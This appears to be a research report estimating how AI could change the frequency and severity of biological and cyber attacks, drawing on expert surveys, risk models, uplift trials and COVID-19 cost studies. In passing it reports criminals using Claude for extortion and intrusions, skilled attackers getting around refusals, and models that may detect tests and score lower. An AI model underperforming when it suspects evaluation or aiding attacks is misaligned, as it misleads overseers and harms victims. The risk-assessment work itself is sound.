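Six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimate for the baseline was also about 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 100 to 68,000. The experts alone gave a median of 5,000 and a range of 58 to 237,000. The agreement between the overall median and Righetti's estimate only weakly supports his figures, because the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. The width of the reviewers' ranges is more informative. The ranges covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for yearly deaths.

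*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a larger survey of people who had not seen his estimates. It asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. Of the experts, 59% had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

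Righetti considers the experts' 0.3% close to his own 0.15%, and suggests that his figure is lower partly because it excludes laboratory accidents. But the survey's threshold is 100,000 deaths and his is 10,000, so the comparison depends on the assumed distribution of severity. Under his lognormal distribution, 95% of epidemics that take off kill at least 100,000 people, which would make his estimate for the survey's event 0.14%. Under the illustrative Pareto distribution, only 19% do, which would make it 0.03%, a tenth of the experts' estimate.

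The probability that harm will reach a threshold also gives only a minimum for expected harm. A 0.3% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. If such events killed 2.5 million people on average, the expected toll would be 7,500 a year.

Righetti reports that the survey's respondents, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply. He suggests that deliberately designing a virus that could kill that many people may be much harder than causing a smaller epidemic. He treats the answers as a check on the historical estimates, not as independent evidence, apparently because the respondents had seen those estimates.

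The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, produced different results. The table shows median forecasts for engineered pathogens up to 2100. The first row comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) and the other two from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary of the tournament.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
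|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups disagree more as the toll rises. The experts' probability is about 2.5 times the superforecasters' in the top row and 100 times in the bottom row.

The superforecasters' probabilities also imply a tail exponent α of about 0.7, since they fall by a factor of five when the toll rises from 1% to 10% of humanity. Marani and colleagues found almost exactly the same exponent for natural epidemics. If the pattern continued, the chance of extinction would be about 0.16%, but the superforecasters gave 0.01%, as if the tail bent sharply downward near its limit. The experts' probabilities fall by a factor of about three at each step, without such a bend. The two groups' disagreement about extinction is therefore largely about the upper limit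 on harm.

These medians are rough evidence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* includes only 14 biosecurity experts among its forecasters, and the answers to separate questions need not be consistent. Compared with the superforecasters, the biosecurity experts expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths and fewer with at least 100,000, yet gave higher odds of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because accidents count toward only one of the questions, but they are hard to reconcile.

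The 2022 and 2025 surveys also conflict. The experts in 2022 put the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at about 0.18% for the years to 2030. Combined with the 2025 estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, this would imply that about 60% of such epidemics kill 80 million people or more. The share is under 1% in the Pareto illustration, and the 2025 respondents thought such extremes were rarer than history suggests. The surveys had different participants and wording, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a change of view. Asking the same people about several death tolls in one survey, and showing them what their answers imply, would expose such conflicts.

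### Damage per attack in the cyber models

Cyber modelers have thousands of recorded losses to draw on, but they still need judgement to match a loss to a kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which the research organization SaferAI led, contains nine models, each with its own estimate of the damage per successful attack. A small fraud and an attack on infrastructure therefore don't have to share one severity curve, which avoids a weakness of the epidemic model.

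The SaferAI researchers set the baseline damage from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. One specialist checked each baseline and suggested corrections.

Nine cybersecurity experts joined only for the next stage, a Delphi study that estimated how AI would change the damage and the other factors in one of the nine models. In a Delphi study, people give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as damage and the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

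Experts can disagree more widely about damage than about success rates, partly because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If an attack already succeeds 30% of the time, the largest increase an expert can estimate is a factor of 3.3. Damage has no such limit, so one expert can estimate a twofold increase and another a hundredfold one.

The researchers also had language models simulate experts, to produce estimates for all nine models cheaply. The simulated experts closely matched the human panel on probabilities, but they often gave lower estimates for quantities and expressed less uncertainty. They are therefore least reliable for quantities such as damage. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

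How researchers combine such estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose eight experts put the damage at $1 million and a ninth at $100 million. SaferAI samples from every expert's distribution and pools the results, so the average would be $12 million, with over 90% of it coming from the ninth expert. Righetti takes the median of his reviewers' answers at each percentile, which would give $1 million however high the ninth estimate was. Pooling is safer if the ninth expert might have noticed a real danger, but the median guards against an expert who misread the question. Righetti suspected that some respondents in the larger survey misread a question, but that question was about the share of people who would attempt an attack, not the death toll.

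The survey for Halstead and Righetti's report on AI-enabled worms did not include a question about how much harm a worm would do. The two researchers instead based their range of $10 billion to $150 billion in damage from an attack today on their own interpretation of the 2017 worms and the scenarios from Lloyd's.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic way to estimate the severity of events that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate a probability and a range of losses for each. The teams would repeat the process regularly, so that each round of estimates could inform the next set of scenarios.

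The precedent is a 2024 exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a US government scheme that shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims from a hypothetical bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the place, time and affected area, and insurers could estimate these losses because they know which buildings and employers they cover.

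Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Records cover only the first group. An event that nobody has thought of gets no probability, but once someone writes a scenario for it, an underwriter can assign one. Detail can also lower an estimate, because spelling out each step of a frightening attack, and each point at which someone could stop it, may show that it is very unlikely. Their mathematical analysis favors keeping the writers and underwriters independent and studying several kinds of risk in parallel.

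In Righetti's model, the method would replace the single lognormal curve with a set of written epidemic scenarios, each with its own death toll and probability. The dispute over epidemics with more than 100 million deaths would then be about specific scenarios, including how such a virus could spread despite isolation and vaccines. The method is weaker for pandemic-class attacks, because an underwriter would not have the fixed area and list of policies that insurers had in the Atlanta exercise. There would also be no past claims, so the probability would still be a judgement.

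## Does AI add attacks or make attacks worse?

"Uplift" is the usual word for the help that AI gives attackers. Frequency uplift raises the number of successful attacks, and severity uplift raises the harm each one does. Researchers who model AI-enabled attacks often assume that AI provides only frequency uplift. Almost all the direct evidence so far concerns frequency, but severity uplift could add far more to expected harm.

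### Three changes to the same set of attacks

Suppose ten attacks succeed each year, each kills at least ten people, and the death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.4, the same value as for terrorism. The table shows how this invented baseline changes if AI doubles the number of attacks, makes the tail heavier, or moves a few attackers to a much deadlier method.

| Change | Median deaths per attack | Mean deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year | Attacks that kill at least 10,000 |
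|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 35 | 350 | once in 1,600 years |
| Twice as many attacks | 16 | 35 | 700 | once in 790 years |
| α falls from 1.4 to 1.2 | 18 | 60 | 600 | once in 400 years |
| One attack in 1,000 kills 1 million people | 16 | 1,035 | 10,350 | once in 94 years |

Doubling the number of attacks doubles the yearly rate of attacks of every size, while a heavier tail raises the rate of large attacks most. If α is 1.2 instead of 1.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people become 1.6 times as common, those that kill at least 10,000 become four times as common, and those that kill at least 10 million become 16 times as common.

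A shift in attack method has the largest effect on mean severity. If every attack killed ten people, and a shift in method then made one in 1,000 kill a million, the mean would rise from 10 to about 1,010 deaths per attack. AI would have to make attacks about 100 times as frequent to add as much expected harm. The shift would be hard to notice, because at ten attacks a year there is about a 90% chance that a decade would pass without one of the deadlier attacks.

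The same AI help can count as frequency uplift or severity uplift, depending on which attacks an analyst groups together. If AI enables a would-be bomber to release a known pathogen instead, there is one more pathogen attack, and the average toll of such attacks may stay the same. But the average toll of all attacks rises if the pathogen kills more people than the bomb would have. A model that covers only epidemics can therefore hold deaths per epidemic fixed and still represent a very dangerous shift from bombs to pathogens.

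### Righetti's scenarios for epidemics

Righetti imagines an AI system that teaches laboratory skills and helps plan an attack. In this scenario, 11% of people with science or engineering degrees could make a virus in a laboratory, up from 1%. Among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share rises from 20% to 40%. He also doubles the share of people without such doctorates who would try, since an attack more likely to work might tempt more people. He keeps the chance that a release grows into an epidemic at 20%, and the death toll from an epidemic at 2.5 million.

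The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, because the people most likely to try, those with doctorates, gain the least from AI. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The effects of skill and willingness on expected deaths multiply. If AI raised science and engineering graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% without changing their willingness to attack, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If it raised only their willingness, to one person in a million each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000 a year. Trials of AI assistance measure its effect on skill but not on willingness.

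Assuming the same death toll for every kind of attacker also becomes harder to defend once AI widens access. By Righetti's central values, the share of expected attacks that come from people with doctorates falls from about 70% without AI to about 20% with it. If everyone else caused a hundredth as many deaths, in line with one reviewer's view, AI would roughly double expected deaths in this scenario instead of multiplying them by seven. Most of the added attacks would then be much less deadly, so average severity would fall while total deaths rose.

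In a second scenario, AI or some other tool also helps experts identify a virus that judges consider comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. Righetti now raises deaths per epidemic too, to 10 million, with a range of 0.1 million to 100 million, and raises the chance that a release takes off to 30%. Expected deaths increase from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year. Most of that increase comes from severity, because the yearly chance of an epidemic is only slightly higher than before, at 1.3%.

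Much of that extra severity lies in the tail. Righetti fits a lognormal curve to his ranges. Under that curve, the wider range raises the median toll from 1 million deaths to about 3 million, and the chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million people from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. The mean of the new curve is about 29 million deaths, almost three times the 10 million he states. The two figures agree only if no epidemic can kill more than 100 million people, so the answer again depends on a cap.

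The six experts who reviewed the model put even more weight on severity. Laboratory and planning help tripled their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but raised their median estimate of expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Adding virus discovery raised the chance slightly, to 0.8%, and expected deaths to 68,000 a year. These are medians of separate answers, so dividing one by another gives only a rough idea of the severity the experts had in mind.

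### Which terms change in the cyber models

In Anterola and colleagues' equation, AI can change the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, but their central calculation holds harm per success fixed. On that basis, AI adds $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. If AI also raised the average harm per success by 10%, it would add about $125 billion. An increase that small would be undetectable in existing loss data, but it would almost double the estimate of the damage AI adds.

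*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lets all the terms change in each of its nine models. The SaferAI team then assigns each term a share of the increase in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which that term grows. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the damage per attack, damage accounts for two-thirds of the increase, because the logarithm of 4 is twice that of 2. No term dominates across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of detection.

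The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by top state agencies and for ransomware on large firms, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might slow attackers down or mislead them. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Both effects make these results weak evidence on damage per attack, and the researchers call all their results illustrative.

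They also looked for target uplift, a form of severity uplift in which AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. This could matter a great deal because larger firms have larger worst breaches. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of it, as AI increased the number of attackers and successful attacks against small firms but made little difference for large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

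Nine human experts estimated how AI affects ransomware attacks against small firms, and the tail of their combined estimate grew heavier as AI capability rose. That tail describes their uncertainty about the average yearly loss, and doesn't show that they expect a heavier tail in the losses from individual attacks.

Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms combines a risk model with a survey. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, 17 to 21 per round, to suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare kind of exploit that the worst worms need. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

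The survey answers don't show whether respondents expected more worms or worse ones. If the chance of a worm tripled, severity stayed the same and such worms were rare, expected damage would also triple. A fivefold rise in damage would suggest worse worms, and a twofold rise would suggest milder ones. But the chance of at least one worm can't exceed 100%, so it grows more slowly than the expected number of worms. If the chance rose from 20% to 60%, the expected number would rise about fourfold.

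The risk model, by contrast, uses the same range of damage per worm, $1 billion to $150 billion, with and without AI. Halstead and Righetti did not ask respondents about it because they thought the question did not depend on cybersecurity knowledge. Their own account of the 2017 worms makes that doubtful. They suggest that AI could help attackers avoid coding errors like the accidental kill switch in WannaCry. AI could also help people who want broad destruction, or find flaws that have no patch. Each of these would make expensive worms a larger share of the total.

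| Model | What AI changes | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, laboratory and planning help | Skill and willingness | Fixed at 2.5 million deaths | 2,000 deaths rising to 14,000 |
| Righetti, with virus discovery | Also the chance of an epidemic | Rises to 10 million deaths | 52,000 deaths |
| Anterola and colleagues | Number of attacks and success rate | Fixed for each type of attack | Rises by $67.9 billion |
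| SaferAI, nine cyber models | All four factors | Varies by scenario | Higher in seven of nine |
| Halstead and Righetti, risk model | Skill and willingness | Fixed range, $1 billion to $150 billion | Rises by $1 billion to $10 billion |

### Trials and safety tests

The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance found no clear benefit for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use AI models or the internet alone for tasks resembling parts of the laboratory work that virus research requires. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

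With so few successes, AI could plausibly have changed the task completion rate by anything from a drop of about nine percentage points to a rise of six. That range excludes the ten-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, at least for novices using mid-2025 AI models. But his scenario concerns people with science or engineering degrees, and later models are more capable, so the trial doesn't rule it out for 2026.

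Other biological tests also measure how well people perform. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams with AI wrote attack plans that were no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no uncertainty ranges, so these differences may be noise. Recent models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could lower their scores.

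AI companies' safety rules distinguish known weapons from novel ones, which roughly matches the difference between access and severity. Anthropic's lower threshold covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and the company has applied it as a precaution since May 2025. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.7 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed its upper threshold, which concerns harm far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.5 as being at the lower of its two levels.

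Those judgments fit the view that AI would help more people carry out attacks before it made the worst attacks more severe. But the companies are judging their own models, and the thresholds are loosely worded. Anthropic acknowledged that its upper threshold, read literally, would already cover many models, and said it would probably revise the text. Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a test of biological sequence design. Anthropic said such a result was necessary but not sufficient to show that a model could help create novel weapons.

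Official cyber tests show a faster change. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model completed it before 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. With ten attempts each, the true rates could be anywhere from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. The test shows that AI can complete a long intrusion, which is evidence of a higher success rate. It doesn't measure the resulting damage, and an intrusion into a simulated network is easier to repeat than one into a real company.

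### AI-assisted attacks on record

The best-documented cases also show attackers doing more with fewer people. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few.

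Neither case gives a severity figure. Victims may not pay the ransom demanded, and a payment leaves out the cost of repairs and lost business. Without AI, a criminal might have attacked fewer organizations, or hired help and attacked just as many. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the cases show that criminals used AI in the attacks but not how much harm it added. Anthropic also sees only misuse of its own models.

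Analysts might eventually be able to use loss records to tell the two kinds of uplift apart, because frequency uplift leaves the share of attacks above each size unchanged and severity uplift raises it. Detecting a fall in the tail exponent α from 1.4 to 1.2 would take roughly 200 attacks above the threshold, if analysts already knew the old value precisely. A shift of method would be much harder to detect. If one attack in 1,000 had become far worse, analysts would need records of about 3,000 attacks for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the worse attacks. Changes in reporting could also look like either kind of uplift, as they probably did in the terrorism record.

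Rising claims from large firms, such as those Chubb reported for 2025, are weak evidence that AI makes attacks more severe, because the claims may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The evidence that AI widens access to attacks is stronger than the evidence that it makes attacks worse, partly because nearly every trial and test measures access. There is also reason to expect access to change first, because untrained people have more to gain from advice than the most capable attackers do. In the SaferAI models, AI helped amateur phishing more than espionage by top agencies. Van der Merwe similarly argued that the most capable states may already be able to cause a $100 billion blackout.

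Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. Several stages depend on physical work and practiced skill. If one stage succeeds 10% of the time and AI raises another from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles but still can't exceed 10%. They caution that AI-directed laboratory equipment is weakening the physical barriers, so this protection may not last.

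For people worried about the most severe attacks, the important question is who gains access. States can cause great damage but often hold back because they fear retaliation. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then put such attacks out of their reach, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. If AI gave individuals that ability again, some might want to do as much damage as possible. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect many people to be willing to launch such worms. Wider access to an existing capability would then produce more attacks and, on average, worse ones.

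AI could also raise a ceiling by making possible something nobody could do before. In biology the main candidate is a pathogen worse than any nature has produced, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Many of the people Righetti interviewed thought an individual, especially a non-expert, was unlikely to discover a new pandemic virus, since professional groups struggle to do so. Some said that better predictions of how well a virus spreads would be a major advance and could make such a discovery more likely. Which side is right affects expected deaths more than the trial results do, because it determines whether deaths per epidemic stay near 2.5 million or rise to 10 million or more.

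Widespread use of AI may also make attacks more severe, even if AI gives attackers no help, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. The report is mainly about accidents and malfunctions, but an attacker who exploited a flaw at one of these companies could also cause losses at many firms at once.

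Whether AI does more harm by adding attacks or by making them worse may depend on the kind of attack. In small-scale cybercrime, each victim's losses are limited, so the number of attacks is likely to matter most. For pandemic-class attacks, rare, extreme events account for much of the expected harm, so even a modest chance that AI makes these attacks more severe outweighs a large, well-measured increase in minor attacks.

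### How AI-aided defense changes severity

Defenders can use AI too, and their response affects both how many attacks succeed and how much harm each one does. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help both sides find flaws, attackers exploit them faster and software companies write patches faster. They doubt that AI will do as much to get users to install those patches. A worm can infect only the computers that are still unpatched when it arrives, so slow installation makes an attack both more likely to succeed and more harmful.

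Patching speed varies widely. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users had installed a typical patch after about 100 days. After attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days. At that pace, a worm released on day ten could reach up to 20% of the servers, about 2.5 times the maximum for one released on day 23.

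Halstead and Righetti think this gap favors attackers for two weeks to three months after the release of a more capable AI model. After about six to 12 months, software that companies have checked with AI before release starts to replace older versions, and the balance may move toward defenders. They consider the longer-term effect uncertain because it depends on how many flaws remain and how much new software people write.

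Restricting access to models could affect severity unevenly. Respondents in the worm survey thought safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, while more skilled ones would get around them. The median respondent still expected less risk with restrictions than with unrestricted release, though some doubted that a four-month head start would give defenders enough time.

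Defense against common crime could have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues assume no AI-aided defense in their $67.9 billion estimate. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented 75%, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and the skilled attackers' share would rise from 27% to about 60%. There would be fewer attacks and less total harm, but the average remaining successful attack would be worse.

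## Costs beyond direct casualties and damage

Righetti estimates that AI help with laboratory work and planning would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, and he values that harm at about $100 billion. That is roughly $8 million per death, so the dollar figure seems to cover only the deaths. An epidemic would also leave survivors ill, close schools and keep healthy people away from shops and planes. In the best-known estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States, deaths make up only about a quarter of the total.

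### What a count of deaths leaves out

*Macroeconomic Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Walmsley, Rose and colleagues, 2021) divides the economic effects of a disaster into five groups. The first two are direct damage to property, business and health, and the cost of repairs. The third is resilience, such as moving staff to another office, which reduces the loss. The fourth is behavioral responses, usually caused by fear, which increase the loss. The fifth is the effect of the other four on suppliers, customers and the wider economy. A count of deaths or wrecked computers covers only part of the direct damage.

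Estimates of lost output miss much of the harm to health and education, or capture it only years later. *Economic burden of long COVID* (Bansal, 2025) estimates that long COVID costs about $1 trillion a year worldwide, and that lost earnings in the United States are about $170 billion a year. Estimates of the share of infected people who develop it range from 1% to 92%, so both totals are very uncertain. Care for other diseases also suffers during a pandemic. COVID-19 disrupted routine immunization in at least 68 countries, affecting more than 80 million children, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. Pupils who miss months of school may have lower earnings decades later.

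An attack's severity also includes any increase in spending on protection that follows it, but not ordinary security spending. Loss of trust is even harder to price. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, lists it among the costs its estimate omits, along with exhaustion among health workers and disruption to children's social development. These harms can make the next disaster worse by weakening institutions.

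### The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, October 2020) estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16.1 trillion, about 90% of a year's output, if the country largely contained it by the fall of 2021. Lost output made up nearly half of that cost.

The $7.6 trillion for lost output is the gap between two forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), from January and July 2020. The gap runs to 2030, and only $2.7 trillion of it falls in 2020 and 2021, so most of the loss depended on the slow recovery that the CBO then expected. The CBO figures are in 2012 dollars, and the gap would be about 14% larger in 2020 dollars.

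For deaths, Cutler and Summers forecast 450,000 from COVID-19 and added 40% for excess deaths from other causes. They valued the resulting 625,000 or so at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion. For lasting illness, they assumed that a third of 3.2 million survivors of severe disease would lose 35% of their remaining healthy life, which gives

3.2 million × 1/3 × 0.35 × $7 million = $2.6 trillion.

The last $1.6 trillion is for anxiety and depression. It assumes that 79 million more adults had symptoms for one year and that each lost a fifth of a healthy year, with a full year valued at $100,000. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because the increase from 11% of adults to 41% comes from comparing two different surveys. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* cites a rise of only 25% in anxiety and depression worldwide in the pandemic's first year. A 25% rise from the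 American starting point of 11% would mean about 7 million more people and a cost of about $0.14 trillion. The true figure could be well above that, because people can have symptoms without having a disorder.

IFP redid the calculation in April 2022 and again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion.

| Part of the cost | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | IFP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
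| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion |
| Resources used by relief programs, and the drag from taxes to pay for them | not counted | $1.0 trillion to $1.9 trillion |
| Lost schooling | not counted | $0.8 trillion to $1.7 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion |
| Lasting physical illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion |
| Anxiety, depression and eating disorders | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion |

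The two totals are similar mostly by coincidence. The economy recovered much faster than the CBO had expected, partly because of government relief, but mental health problems affected more people and lasted twice as long as expected. The estimated number of deaths roughly doubled, to between 1.1 million and 1.4 million, but their cost hardly changed because IFP valued the years of life lost instead of assigning the same dollar value to every death.

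IFP also valued health inconsistently. It valued a healthy year at about $500,000 when counting deaths, but kept Cutler and Summers' $20,000 for a year of anxiety or depression, which assumes a healthy year is worth $100,000. At $500,000, the mental health item would be $12 trillion to $32 trillion, more than everything else in the table combined.

A later estimate, from USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023), puts lost output alone at $14 trillion. It compares four years of output, $103 trillion, with a modeled $117 trillion without the pandemic. The modeled figure looks much too high, because the CBO's pre-pandemic forecast for the same four years is about $91 trillion in 2020 dollars. The CBO-based estimates of lost output therefore deserve more weight.

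Narrower estimates are much smaller. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, combined lost income growth with the value of the lives lost and estimated the cost of the first million deaths at $3.57 trillion, less than a quarter of IFP's total.

The response to an epidemic also changes its cost. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Irons et al., 2025) estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States $4.6 trillion in 2020, and that better policies would have cut this to $1.9 trillion while probably saving more than 100,000 lives. Those policies include masks, testing and contact tracing but no school closures, because the cost of lost learning outweighed the benefits of closing schools.

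### Fear and clean-up

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, most of the lasting economic damage came from people who stopped flying. Walmsley and colleagues report an earlier study which found that firms in the World Trade Center cut the potential loss of output by 72% by moving quickly to other offices. More than 80% of the remaining loss came from a fall in air travel and tourism that lasted almost two years, so fear made the remaining loss about five times as large as it would otherwise have been. They also cite studies of other disasters in which fear multiplied business losses by ten to 100.

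Measuring avoidance is difficult because closures and fear keep people at home at the same time. To separate them, Walmsley and colleagues surveyed 1,328 American adults in the spring of 2021. They asked how much each person had cut back on activities such as eating out, shopping and flying since before the pandemic, and whether this was mainly because the activity was unavailable or because the person wanted to avoid infection. Avoidance alone reduced these activities by 40% to 70%. The split between fear and closures is approximate because people had to recall their habits from more than a year earlier and report their own motives.

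In the same survey, workers spent 1.25 fewer days a week at their workplaces but 0.86 more days working at home, replacing about two-thirds of the missing days. People also skipped about 1.1 medical visits each over six months to avoid infection and replaced only about 0.4 of them with remote appointments.

In the economic model that Walmsley and colleagues built from these data, mandatory closures caused by far the most damage, and avoidance was another prominent cause. A chemical attack or a small anthrax release would probably bring fewer closures, so fear could account for a larger share of the damage. Walmsley and colleagues suggest that clearer public information about risk would be a relatively cheap way to reduce that fear.

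Clean-up can also cost more than the monetary value assigned to the deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, a loss of $35 million at the value Cutler and Summers assign to each death. Estimates of the cost of decontaminating the mail centers and offices run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main mail center in Washington stayed closed for about two years. The clean-up cost depends on how many buildings the spores reached and how clean they have to be before people return, and would have been much the same if nobody had died.

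### Deaths after ransomware attacks on hospitals

Attacks on hospital computers cause harm that loss databases don't record. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays, with the records of Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier version of the paper covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of care, and recovered within three weeks.

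To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. These patients were sicker than average, since people with long stays are more likely to be there on any given day. The researchers therefore measured how much more often these patients died than recently discharged ones, and compared that difference with the one at hospitals that had not been attacked. They found 1.27 extra deaths per 100 patients, 34% above the usual rate of 3.7. Using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, they found 1.40 extra deaths per 100, or 38% above the usual rate.

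The standard errors in the paper's appendix give the 1.27 estimate a plausible range of 0.4 to 2.1. The earlier version, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, found a rise of only 0.77 per 100, which was not quite statistically significant. It also found no rise in deaths within 30 days, so some patients who died in the hospital during an attack might have died soon after going home if there had been no attack.

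An attacked hospital had about 3,300 Medicare admissions a year. If each lasted five days, about 45 Medicare patients would be in the hospital on a given day, and the published estimates imply roughly 0.6 extra deaths per hospital. Across all 163 hospitals, that is around 100 deaths in six years, not counting patients outside Medicare. At $7 million per death, the deaths amount to roughly $4 million per hospital. The researchers estimate that an average hospital lost $1.5 million in revenue, so a database that recorded only lost revenue would miss most of the harm.

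The effect also varied widely around the average. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, the earlier version found that deaths rose by 36% to 55%, and by 62% to 73% among Black patients. Many attacks disrupted little or nothing. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 44% of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers disrupted care.

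### Losses to victims and losses to society

Some of the money a victim loses can go to others. In the hospital study, nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, and emergency revenue across the region did not change. Most of the $1.5 million that an attacked hospital lost therefore went to its neighbors, where the study found no rise in deaths. Counting only the attacked hospitals' losses would greatly overstate the financial cost to society. Adding up the supply-chain losses from NotPetya could overstate its cost for the same reason.

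Government relief is a much larger transfer. The US government provided about $4.65 trillion in COVID-19 relief, according to *COVID-19* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. IFP calculates that $3.8 trillion of the $4.2 trillion spent by April 2022 was a cash transfer from future taxpayers to people living then. Only the resources that the programs used up count toward the pandemic's cost, plus the economic activity that the eventual taxes discourage, which IFP puts at 10% to 30% of the total.

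Ransoms and stolen money are also transfers, but few people would count a thief's gain as a benefit to society. Estimates of the cost of cybercrime, such as the $500 billion a year from Lukosiute and colleagues, usually include the victim's whole loss.

Some lost output is made up later. A buyer who can't get a car this month may buy one next month, and a factory can run extra shifts to catch up. Multiplying the length of a shutdown by normal daily output therefore overstates the loss unless the estimate allows for catching up. This matters most for short cyberattacks. Output tied to a date, such as a concert or a flight, is usually lost permanently.

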